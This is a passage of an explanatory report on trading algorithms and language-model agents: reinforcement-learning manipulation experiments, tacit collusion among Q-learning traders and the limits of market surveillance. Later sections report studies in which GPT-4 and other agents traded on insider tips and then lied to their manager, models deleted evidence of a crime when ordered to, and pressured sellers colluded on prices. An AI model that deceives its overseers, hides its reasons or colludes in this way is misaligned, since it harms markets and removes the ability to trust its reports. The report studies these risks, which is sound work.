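Tsaknaki and colleagues studied whether a program can find one. Their simulated market contains no other traders, only a version of the Almgren-Chriss equations. Each trade changes the price permanently:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*v*ₜ) + σξₜ,

where σ is now the volatility per step and ξₜ is random noise, as before. The trader pays or receives *S*ₜ₋₁ + κ*v*ₜ per share, where κ measures temporary impact. A purchase of *v* shares has the permanent impact

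*f*(*v*) = θ*v*^δ,

and a sale of the same size has the opposite impact. If δ is 1, impact is linear. If δ is less than 1, it is concave, which means that a trade twice as large moves the price less than twice as much.

If *q*ₜ is the number of shares the trader has just after step *t*, the expected cash at the end is

E[*X*] = Σ*f*(*v*ₜ)*q*ₜ − κΣ*v*ₜ².

The first sum is the gain from moving the price, since each trade changes the value of whatever the trader then holds. The second is the cost of temporary impact. Volatility doesn't appear in the formula because random price movements average out.

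With linear impact, the first sum is θΣ*v*ₜ*q*ₜ. Since *q*ₜ = *q*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ, each term can be rewritten as

*v*ₜ*q*ₜ = ½(*q*ₜ² − *q*ₜ₋₁² + *v*ₜ²).

When these terms are added up, the squared holdings cancel, because the trader starts and ends with nothing. That leaves

E[*X*] = (θ/2 − κ)Σ*v*ₜ².

Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003, so the number in brackets is −0.00025. Under linear impact, every possible round trip would therefore lose money, whatever its timing. (If θ were more than twice κ, even linear impact would allow a profit, because in this model the permanent impact of a trade doesn't affect the price of that trade itself.)

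### Twenty purchases and one sale

Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ to 0.1, which makes impact extremely concave. A trade 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as much. Buying a given number of shares in 20 equal pieces therefore raises the price about 15 times as much as buying them all at once.

The trader has 21 steps. Suppose it buys α shares at each of the first 20 and sells all 20α at the last. Its holdings after each purchase are α, 2α and so on up to 20α, which add up to 210α, and each purchase raises the price by 0.0001α^0.1. The squared trades add up to 20α² + (20α)² = 420α². The expected cash is therefore

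E[*X*] = 0.0001 × 210 × α^1.1 − 0.0003 × 420 × α² = 0.021α^1.1 − 0.126α².

The trader's profit is largest when α is about 0.070. The trader then buys 1.41 shares at an average of 0.00075 above the starting price and sells them at 0.00111 above it, making about 0.00036 per share, or 0.0005 in total. With linear impact and the same θ, these trades would have lost about 0.0005.

The trader can do better by splitting up the sale, which reduces its temporary cost. With 18 equal purchases followed by three equal sales, the best possible profit is about 0.0010. Tsaknaki and colleagues prove a formula for the best trade size in plans like this, which buy at one speed and sell at another. No such formula exists if the trader can choose every trade freely, so the researchers ran a standard numerical optimizer from 500 random starting points and took the best result.

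Real markets probably don't offer this opportunity. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.1 and nothing else changed, the best profit from 20 purchases and one sale would fall by a factor of about 50, to about 0.00001. The plan also relies on slow purchases moving the price much further than a quick one of the same total size. But the evidence for the square-root law described earlier suggests that an order's impact depends on its total size and hardly at all on how long it takes.

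The manipulated price also persists in the model. After the final sale, it is still about 0.0014 above where it began, although the trader has no shares left. The trader could push the price up without limit by repeating the plan. In a real market, others would presumably sell once the price had risen for no reason. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest studying impact that fades over time as a next step.

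### A learner against a statistician

Tsaknaki and colleagues mainly studied whether a trader who doesn't know the rules could find the manipulation from limited data. They compared two ways of trying.

The first is a reinforcement-learning program whose only inputs are its holdings, the time step and the price. It uses one neural network to set the size of each trade and a second to estimate the future reward from that trade. The program trains for 500 episodes, each a complete round trip.

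The second algorithm is given the form of the equations but not the values of θ, κ or δ. It estimates them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each split into equal pieces, and passes the estimates to the numerical optimizer. Because its success depends heavily on the orders in the sample, the researchers repeated this procedure 100 times.

The table shows the average cash from 1,000 test round trips at three levels of volatility. An asterisk marks a profit that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The last two rows are averages over the 100 repetitions and have no asterisks because statistical significance varied between repetitions.

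| Method | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan with two speeds, true parameters | 0.0013* | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Numerical optimizer, true parameters | 0.0023* | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 episodes | 0.0005* | 0.0005* | 0.0011 |
| Estimated parameters, 500 orders | −0.1071 | −0.2562 | −0.5942 |
| Estimated parameters, 5,000 orders | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | −0.4082 |

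With equal amounts of data, the learning program did far better than the statistician at every level of volatility. Given ten times as much data as the program, the statistician did better at the lowest level but not at the middle one.

The statistician's losses are far larger than the possible profits, presumably because underestimating κ makes large trades look cheap. A single trade of 15 shares, the most the model allows, has a temporary cost of 0.0675, more than 100 times the best profit from 20 purchases and one sale.

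The comparison is rather unfair to the statistician, though. In the model, the price a trader pays differs from the previous market price by exactly κ times the size of the trade, so one trade would be enough to work out κ. The estimation method instead averages over whole orders, which lets random price movements obscure κ. The learning program receives a reward that already contains the true κ.

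At the middle volatility, only the learning program's profit is statistically significant. Tsaknaki and colleagues also count two other methods as successes there, but the plan with two speeds narrowly fails the test (*p* = 0.07), and the statistician with 5,000 orders passes in only 5% of repetitions, about as often as expected by luck. The optimizer with the true parameters earned about five times as much as the program, but it held more shares, so its results varied more and its profit was harder to distinguish from luck.

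No strategy makes a statistically significant profit at the highest volatility, which Tsaknaki and colleagues derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The manipulation's expected profit is the same at any volatility, but the program's results at this level have a standard deviation of 0.0434. If the true average profit is 0.0005 per round trip, a trader would need about 30,000 round trips to be reasonably sure of making a profit. That would take more than 45 years at 0.39 trading days each, the length the researchers assume for an order.

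However, this level is probably too high. The figure of 0.0168 is meant to be the volatility over a whole order, but the model applies it at each of the 21 steps, so the price is 4.6 times as volatile over the order as intended. Spread over the steps, the figure would be about 0.0037 per step, not far above the middle level, and the program would need about 1,400 round trips, or a little over two years. The researchers also chose θ and κ in proportion to the original figure, so it isn't clear which numbers need correcting. The experiment can't show whether a program could learn this from trading a stock as volatile as Microsoft.

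### How much did the program have to discover?

Early in training, the program bought and sold with no clear direction. By the end of training, it bought steadily for 20 steps and sold everything at the last step. The program chose only the buying in what looks like a pump-and-dump, because the rules require a round trip and so force the final sale.

That makes the task much easier. By the formula above, 20 equal purchases followed by a forced sale are profitable whenever each purchase is smaller than about 0.137 shares. The model treats buying and selling symmetrically, so 20 equal sales followed by a forced purchase earn the same profit. The program only had to learn to keep trading in one direction and keep its trades small.

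The direction seems to come from the way the researchers wrote the reward, which is

*r*ₜ = *S*ₜ*v*ₜ − κ*v*ₜ².

The first term is positive when the program buys, as though it received the price of the shares instead of paying it. The immediate reward is largest for a purchase of *S*ₜ/2κ shares. If the share price starts at 1, which would fit the volatility figures, this purchase would be about 1,700 shares, far above the limit of 15. The reward therefore strongly favors buying, even if the purchases don't move the price.

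Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the buying follows from the reward. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the program sold first and bought the shares back at the end. The corrected reward is close to the trader's real cash flow, but it may have a similar problem. The program discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so selling a share for 1 now and buying it back for 1 twenty steps later seems to earn 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. This apparent gain is about 500 times the profit per share from manipulation in the worked example, and it would exist even if trades did not affect the price.

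The reward doesn't explain why the program's trades were so small. If its purchases were all equal, the standard deviation of its results implies that it bought about 0.05 shares per step, whereas the published formula would favour buying the limit of 15. Either training stopped well short of the best policy for that reward, or the program the researchers ran differs from the formula they published.

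It is also doubtful that the program learned its strategy from its own effect on the price. The standard deviation of its results is about 2.6 times σ at all three levels of volatility, so it must have held about the same number of shares each time. In the worked example, one purchase raises the price by about 0.00008. At the highest volatility, the random movement in a single step is typically about 200 times as large. More noise should have made the effect harder to learn from and changed the result, unless the researchers trained the program once and tested the same policy at every level.

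The obvious check is to train the same program with linear impact, where every round trip loses money. If it still bought for 20 steps, the pattern would come from the reward and the forced sale, not from an opportunity it had discovered. A better experiment would reward the program only for its final cash and let it choose when to sell.

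## Would learned manipulation be new, and would today's detectors notice it?

A learned tactic could be new in two senses. It might be a way of manipulating markets that nobody has described before, or a known method that leaves unfamiliar traces in the order records. The first kind might fall outside the law. The second is mainly a problem for surveillance teams, because their alerts may be designed to detect slightly different patterns.

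### Old tricks in the simulations

The learning experiments described so far produced nothing new in the first sense.

| Experiment | Tactic | Already known from | Unfamiliar traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Spoofing, supplied as a ready-made move | Many prosecutions | None (the model has no order book) |
| García Arenas | Tilting the order book, then trading on the other side | Spoofing | The false order comes first, and its owner may want it to trade |
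| Mizuta | Pump-and-dump | Old stock frauds | None obvious |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | Benchmark manipulation | LIBOR | The manipulator's trading partners gain |
| Zhou and colleagues | Repeated pump-and-dump | Old stock frauds | One cycle takes about 220 days |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Dynamic arbitrage | Economic theory, 2004 | The purchases look like an ordinary split order |

The six experiments produced four tactics, all of them already known. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, also trained a manipulator, but they defined it by its reward, so it didn't discover manipulation either. García Arenas's two market makers came closest to a new tactic by dividing the work, with one tilting the order book and the other profiting from it.

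This is weak evidence that programs will never invent anything. Mizuta's program could only buy, sell or wait, and García Arenas's market makers had seven actions, so they had little room to find new strategies. Researchers also tend to name what they find after the nearest known trick. If a program made money in a way that matched no known trick, they might well blame a flaw in the simulator.

### Collusion without a conversation

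Tacit collusion is probably the most serious harm that today's alerts were not built to find. Competitors collude tacitly when they hold back for their joint benefit without agreeing to do so. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied whether trading programs could learn to do this.

Their market extends Kyle's model. In each period, people trade a new short-lived security, such as an option about to expire, whose value *v* becomes public at the end. Two or more speculators know *v* in advance, and noise traders order a random amount. Dou and colleagues add investors who ignore news and simply buy more when the price is low. These investors' demand is

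*z* = −ξ(*p* − *p*₀),

where *p* is the price, *p*₀ is the security's expected value and ξ measures how strongly they respond to the price. A market maker sees only *y*, the total ordered by the speculators and noise traders, and sets the price that minimizes the expected value of

(*y* + *z*)² + θ(*p* − *v*)².

The first term is the cost of the market maker's remaining inventory, and the second is the cost of setting a wrong price. If ξ is large, the investors who ignore news absorb nearly all the orders, and the price is close to *p*₀ + *y*/ξ. If ξ is close to zero, the market maker sets prices as in Kyle's original model.

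In the main simulations, ξ is 500, so an order for 500 shares raises the price by about $1. Suppose two speculators, A and B, both know the security is worth $1 more than expected. Ignoring noise, the model gives these results.

| | Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | Profits of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 and 167 | $0.67 | $56 and $56 |
| Cartel | 125 and 125 | $0.50 | $62.50 and $62.50 |
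| A cheats on the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | $0.625 | $70 and $47 |

Under competition, neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. Both would earn more if they both bought less, but each would then be tempted to cheat by buying more. Such a cartel would also make the price less accurate, because the price would reflect only half of the news instead of two-thirds.

### What the programs do

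Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program sees the last period's price and value and the current value, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. For every situation *s* and order *x*, it stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *x*) of the profit the order will bring, including later profits. After each trade it updates one of these estimates:

new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + α × [π + ρ × (highest *Q* in the next situation)].

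Here π is the profit just made, ρ is how much the next period counts (0.95) and α is the weight given to the latest experience (0.01). If the old estimate is 1,000 and the latest trade implies a value of 900, the new estimate is 999.

The programs choose their orders at random at first, then increasingly choose whichever order has the highest estimate. They exchange no messages and have no information that rivals exist. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

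Dou and colleagues measure the result by

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel.

### Profit through punishment

With very little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75 and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. (Even a perfect cartel of two can earn only 12.5% more.)

To find out why neither program cheated, the researchers disturbed the price with an unexpected order. When this order was 0.25% of a program's usual order, nothing happened. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, the programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount each time, and had mostly returned to their usual trading two periods later. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, which Green and Porter described in 1984. A cartel member who can't see what the others do treats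 a suspiciously large price move as a sign of cheating and competes fiercely for a while.

Dou and colleagues also forced one program to cheat for a single period. It gained at first, but in the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, Δ dropped to zero. This test is the most convincing because it shows that the extra profit depended on watching the price.

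The programs can do all this without understanding punishment. Early in training, when they all trade at random, large orders look good. All the programs then trade aggressively, profits fall and the estimates for large orders slowly decline. Eventually, small orders look better after a modest price move. They cause another modest move, which leads to more small orders. After a big price move, large orders still look best, so the programs go back to them. This affects a cheat in the same way as deliberate punishment would.

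### Profit through a shared mistake

Price triggers work only if prices reveal how much the speculators traded. When Dou and colleagues used a thousand times as much noise and forced one program to cheat, it kept its gain and its rival did not react. But the two programs still earned an average of about 54 each per period, compared with the 49 or so that the model's formulas give for competition.

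They earned more because both had learned to undervalue larger orders. Suppose noise traders buy 100 shares at the same time as A, which raises the price by 20 cents. This costs A $37.50 if A is buying 187.5 shares, but only $25 if A is buying 125. A run of bad luck therefore lowers the program's profit estimate more for the larger order. Once that estimate falls below the others, the program stops choosing the order, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck makes an estimate too high, the program keeps choosing the order and later results correct the estimate.

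Dou and colleagues call the first route to profit "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". More noise weakens the first and strengthens the second, so Δ is high when there is very little noise or a great deal, and lower in between. When ξ is low, only the second route appears, whatever the level of noise. Adding speculators reduces Δ on both routes. Programs that care more about future profits collude more through punishment, but this has almost no effect on the shared mistake.

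In the low-noise market, the investors who ignore news lost about 108 per period to the two programs. In the high-noise market, they lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. Two competing speculators would have taken about 98, so most of these losses would have occurred without collusion. Collusion cost the other traders about 10 more per period and made prices less accurate.

### Does it survive better tests?

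Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. They accept that some earlier research would not count the shared mistake as collusion, but the label does not affect how much other traders lose.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested whether trading programs that behave like a cartel punish a member that cheats. The study copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a period, and compared the two versions. Both used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the cheating. The Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, but the rival never reacted to the cheating. Cheating raised a trader's profit by 23% of what it would earn in one competitive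 period. The near-cartel behaviour disappeared when the traders could also learn from what their unchosen orders would have earned.

This supports Dou and colleagues' account of the shared mistake, but it's a weaker challenge to their account of punishment. Tran and Yu used Kyle's original market, which doesn't include the investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues also expect no effective punishment there. With less noise, Tran and Yu found a weak reaction to cheating, though cheating was still profitable.

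They also trained a small language model to trade against copies of itself. In one market it learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the security's value. The copies earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would, but they ignored each other and traded the same way when alone. By Tran and Yu's formula, the same habit in a market with half as much noise would be far more aggressive than competitive trading. High profits are therefore poor evidence of collusion unless someone also tests how the traders react when one of them cheats.

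Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found punishment in a trading game. Two programs each had to sell 100 shares in ten steps, and faster selling lowered the price for both. All ten pairs of programs learned to sell more slowly at first than competition would predict, which reduced their costs. The researchers then forced one program to open with the first trade of a plan that would have exploited the other. The second program sold faster over the next few steps, which wiped out the first program's gain in every pair. A milder response would have earned the second program more, so it apparently wasn't just choosing the most profitable response to a lower price.

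Koulouris and Campajola's programs used deep learning and trained on 40,000 sales, or 400,000 steps. Dou and colleagues' programs needed at least 20 million periods and sometimes 50 billion. If a new contract expired every minute of the American trading day, 20 million periods would take about 200 years. The newer result weakens the objection that programs learn to collude too slowly to matter. However, Koulouris and Campajola removed almost all random price movement and all other traders, so each program could easily detect what its rival had done.

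Research on programs that set shop prices gives further reasons for doubt:

- According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), earlier studies found that more advanced algorithms beat Q-learning without colluding, and that Q-learning programs didn't collude when they had trained outside the market they later worked in. The second finding matters for trading because firms usually train their programs in private simulations.
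- *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that several standard algorithms, which learn to avoid actions with poor average results, settled on competitive prices where Q-learning colluded.
- *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between language-model agents, such as in how patient they are, undermine collusion.

On the other side, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) argues that programs can learn to collude much faster without built-in economic knowledge.

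Both routes to collusive profit are fragile. Punishment needs clear prices and few competitors, which are unlikely in a busy market. The shared mistake can survive any amount of noise, but a firm that corrected it in its own program would earn more at once and face no punishment, so competitive firms have a strong reason to look for the correction. The mistake seems most likely to last if many firms rely on the same software. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can tolerate naive traders as long as their errors are independent, and that programs that use the same model or similar data may share their errors.

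### What today's alerts might miss

A spoofing alert would find no false orders from the colluding programs, because every order they send is meant to trade. The harm comes from the shares they don't buy, which leave no orders for any alert to flag.

A classifier trained on court cases has no examples of learned manipulation to learn from. It might also miss familiar tactics in an unfamiliar form. Investigators chose the measurements used in spoofing alerts as proxies for intent, based on how human spoofers behave. A program like García Arenas's market maker may behave differently. Researchers have also trained simulated manipulators against detectors, so a detector that works today may stop working.

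Each observer may also have only part of the evidence, as with manipulation across several markets. If two firms' programs each hold back a little, neither firm's compliance department will see anything odd in its own records.

### What a learned tactic can't easily hide

A regulator with complete order records, such as those in the Consolidated Audit Trail, can see all the traders at once. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes that regulators also run programs to collect anonymized data from many firms and look for signs of collusion.

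A regulator could also look for collusion in profits. In the low-noise market of Dou and colleagues, a speculator's profit in a single period has a standard deviation of roughly 57, mostly because the size of the news varies. About 600 periods would therefore be enough to distinguish the colluding programs' average profit from the competitive one. That's a small amount of data, but the regulator would first have to know the competitive profit. Nobody knows this for a real market, and a firm that earns more than its rivals may just be better at trading.

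People have detected tacit collusion before without any alert. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the bid-ask spread at 25 cents or more. They needed only the dealers' quote records, and their finding led to official investigations. But missing prices are much easier to notice than orders that are all slightly too small.

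Investigators can also test programs in a way that they can't test human suspects. If they obtain two firms' programs, they can copy them, force one copy to cheat and watch what the other does, as Tran and Yu did. The test would be less reliable if the programs had kept learning since the period under investigation, because the copies might now behave differently.

Learning to manipulate a noisy market also takes a great many trials, as the earlier examples showed, and repeating a tactic that many times gives surveillance teams plenty of evidence. Real competitors would probably change their behaviour or complain to the exchange, unlike the other traders in most of the simulations.

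Today's systems would probably detect a program that learned ordinary spoofing and did it all day, since its trading would resemble that of people they have already caught. They would be less likely to detect manipulation spread across several markets, and very unlikely to detect tacit collusion.

### Official warnings, and the missing case

The Dutch market regulator, the AFM, warned in 2023 that self-learning trading algorithms could end up manipulating markets, possibly in ways that supervisors would not recognize. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised a similar concern in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). According to Global Trading's report, Hall said that trading programs could collude in ways that evade detection.

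In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

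All these warnings concern what could happen. No regulator appears to have publicly accused a firm of manipulation that its program learned by itself. In the spoofing convictions described earlier, people chose the tactic even when software carried it out.

The lack of a case is only weak evidence that learned manipulation doesn't happen, because regulators would have to find it with alerts that may not be suited to it. Also, if a program learned ordinary spoofing, the order records alone would not show whether a person had written the rule or the program had found it in training. An investigator would have to examine how the firm built the program, and might have little reason to do so if the firm agreed to pay a fine.

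## What do language-model trading agents do when rules stand in the way of profit?

A program trained by reinforcement learning starts with no information about manipulation or the laws against it. A language model's training text covers both, probably including news stories about Navinder Sarao and many explanations of layering, so the model doesn't need thousands of trials to learn that a false order can move a price. Its owner can also tell it in one sentence not to post such orders. A manager can later ask it why it traded, though the answer may be false.

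An agent can also move prices without trading, by spreading rumours as human manipulators have long done. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) simulates a reinforcement-learning trader that uses a language model to write social-media posts that affect the price.

### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what GPT-4 would do under pressure when an illegal trade could help it. They reported the results in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated trader managing a portfolio for a fictional firm, WhiteStone. It could trade, send messages and record its reasoning privately.

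The researchers wrote the start of the story themselves. Alpha's manager, Amy, says that the firm is doing badly and needs a better quarter. Alpha looks for promising trades and finds none. Then a colleague, Sally, passes on a tip about a merger that nobody has announced yet. Alpha knows that the firm doesn't accept insider trading. (Insider trading is a different offence from manipulation, but the conflict between profit and the law is the same.)

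GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When it reported the trade to Amy, it gave some other reason, such as market trends, about nine times out of ten, although nobody had told it to lie. It usually kept to that story when Amy asked directly whether it had known about the merger. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that GPT-4's readiness to trade on the tip also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. It changed substantially between prompts that encouraged profit and prompts that strongly discouraged such trades.

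### Later versions of the test

Results since then vary widely. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) combined phrases from the original experiment into 149 new prompts, and most responses were refusals. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger version of the experiment with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. It tested every combination of four system prompts and five kinds of pressure 100 times per model, first with one agent and then with a team of three. In the team, Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena trades and reports to the manager.

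| Share of all runs | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 68% |
| Also hid the reason in the report | 32% | 62% |
| Also kept up the story when questioned | 31% | 62% |

Nearly all of the difference between teams and single agents comes from how often they traded on the tip. Under the harshest pressure, which the study calls existential, teams traded on it in 96% of runs and single agents in 42%. Agents that traded on the tip hid the reason about 91% of the time, whether they worked alone or in a team.

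Teamwork itself may not be the cause. Maya's role is to pass on relevant public and private signals, so a team that acts on the tip is partly following its job descriptions. Giving the single agent the same description would be a fairer test. The seven models are also older and weaker than those brokers now offer their customers.

A related experiment in *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) covers more of the well-known commercial models. It had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency trading firm, with instructions to protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive and then, injured, sends a message asking for help. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages.

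The models deleted the messages in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first stated that the messages were evidence of a crime. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large did so every time. GPT-5.2 never deleted anything and tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3 Pro deleted the messages nine times out of ten, whereas the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

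In case studies of current models, Anthropic separates harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it acts against its instructions. The deleted messages are an example of harmful compliance. Alpha's trade is closer to agentic misalignment, since the firm had ruled it out. A bank that wants to obey the law mainly has to worry about misalignment, but a regulator also has to worry about harmful compliance at banks that want their agents to break the law.

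### Is it a lie if the model is playing a part?

Some researchers doubt that the insider-trading test shows deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that the model is in effect told to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and questions whether deceiving a character in that role-play should count as deception.

Shkolnikov investigated this with two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. After the trade, Amy asked whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model leaned towards a false answer. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models' answers therefore depended on whether they could mislead Amy, so the models were not just continuing a familiar story.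 The effect also depended heavily on wording, and shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the questions were phrased negatively.

Other results fit the role-play explanation better. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made both models more inclined to hide the tip, even when hiding it would forfeit the gains. A trader who cared only about returns would have confessed in that case. The models also hid the tip much more readily when the prompt added the cover story than when they had only a motive, by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

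Shkolnikov concludes that such experiments can't show that a deceptive aim belongs to the model itself. That seems right, but it is little reassurance to anyone who deploys one. A real trading agent also gets its role and goal from a prompt, and a false report misleads the manager who reads it whether the aim came from the model or the prompt.

### Keeping to trading rules

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave current models $100,000 each in a simulated account and let them trade for ten days, with three decisions a day. The rules varied between settings. Some banned short selling (selling borrowed shares) or reselling shares on the day of purchase. Others banned trades after a large price move or capped position size. The software rejected any order that broke the rules.

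| Model | Orders that broke a rule | Sessions without any orders | Rule-breaking rate in the other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 42.5% | 14% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 17.2% | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra appears to break the rules least often in the first column, but Luo and colleagues counted sessions without orders as free of violations. The last column excludes those sessions, and the three models' results there are almost the same.

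The original prompt omitted some facts that the models needed, such as how many shares they had bought that day. Adding these facts changed the share of orders rejected for any reason only slightly, from 8.9% to 7.8% for Astra and from 11.5% to 12.3% for Claude Fable. All three models had more rejections with an aggressive persona than with a conservative one, but a goal of making money without being detected had no consistent effect.

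Many of these violations look more like mistakes than attempts to profit. In one earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the share had risen 15.4%, above the permitted 10%, and then tried to sell 900 shares at that price while stating that the order complied with every rule. The experiment could not have revealed manipulation, because the models' orders did not affect prices.

### Judging other traders

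Luo and colleagues also asked the models to act as market surveillance. Each model had to decide whether a marked record belonged to a manipulative pattern, such as spoofing, wash trading or pump-and-dump, given up to four neighbouring records on each side. Half of the 900 marked records belonged to such a pattern.

Kimi K3 and Claude Fable had the best F1 scores among the language models, at 71% and 70%. A simple statistical classifier scored 89% overall and 100% on spoofing. The comparison favoured the classifier, which had trained on 900 labelled examples from the same generator, while the language models had seen none. But the language models had also relied on hints in account names. Claude Fable scored 83.5% when the names revealed a trader's role, and neutral names lowered the scores of all four models tested by 8 to 18 points.

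Judging by their precision and recall, Claude Fable flagged roughly a quarter of the honest records and Kimi K3 flagged more than half. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary trading, since the test placed honest records beside manipulative ones. They are still far too high for a market in which one order sequence in 10,000 is manipulative.

In another test, models reviewed orders from the earlier DeepSeek runs and decided whether the software should accept them. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it saw only the order, the account and the rules. When it also read the trader's explanation, it approved 19. An instruction to check each rule reduced that to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind, but the result is a reason not to treat an agent's explanation of its trade as evidence that the trade was legal.

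### Talking sellers and stubborn bidders

Language models can agree on a price directly, unlike the Q-learning programs that came to trade like a cartel. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a metals market with five sellers, who valued each lot at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. The competitive price was therefore $90. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, and the sellers could send each other messages.

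Some sellers also received a message from their chief executive saying they would be decommissioned if their margins were too low. In some sessions an overseer, also a language model, read the sellers' messages and could restrict them. The average trade prices were as follows.

| | No overseer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| No message from the chief executive | $90.52 | $86.24 |
| Message from the chief executive | $96.26 | $96.16 |

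Oversight lowered the price only when the sellers were under no pressure to make a profit. The evidence that messages cause collusion is weaker. Sellers who couldn't send messages traded at $87.71 on average, but the confidence interval overlaps with the one for sellers who could. Those who could send messages also earned less in total, about $451 per session compared with $613, though that difference is uncertain too.

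High prices don't prove collusion. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a 1962 experiment in which people who knew only their own valuations soon reached the competitive price. With 11 buyers and 11 sellers, the agents should have made six trades per round at about $2.00. By the fifth round, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents were trading at $2.24 and GPT-5.4 agents at $1.82, and both made only about four trades. The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent at a time without closing the gap. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the competitive price, at $2.13. An investigator who saw only Gemini's prices might suspect the sellers of collusion, when the agents were just bad at reaching a deal.

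Tran and Yu had language models trade in Kyle's market, using a prompt that never mentioned competition or collusion. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly the amount predicted under competition. The smaller Qwen3-8B traded far too aggressively when there was little noise trading and traded less than a cartel would when there was a lot, apparently because it didn't adjust its orders to the market's depth. In a separate pricing game, only one of nine untrained language-model agents punished a rival for cheating.

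Trading agents can also cause harm without breaking any rule. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets and found that agents that succeed in maximising their own profit can make prices more volatile.

### How much real money do they trade?

Private investors can already hand their accounts to such agents. Robinhood began letting technically minded customers connect their own AI assistants in May 2026 and opened its service to all customers in September. By the September launch, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, according to 卜 (Bu)'s article *睡着觉也能炒股？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The agents carried out nearly 30 million operations a day, or about 200 per account, though most of these were presumably not trades.

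Robinhood's customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. The agent can use only the money in its own account, and by default the customer approves every trade. A planned feature will let it follow a standing strategy, even overnight.

Professional traders are more hesitant, and those St. Clair quoted in Risk.net on 20 November 2026 called agentic trading "a long way off". They have an interest in saying so, but the agents' results so far partly support them. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that most of the leading models entered in public contests, four of them run by the startup Nof1, lost money and traded too much.

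*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose agents on historical data and traced their returns mainly to exposure to a rising market. The agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late, and they earned just as much when news headlines were removed from their inputs. Some beat the market, but a year of trading was too short to tell most of the models apart.

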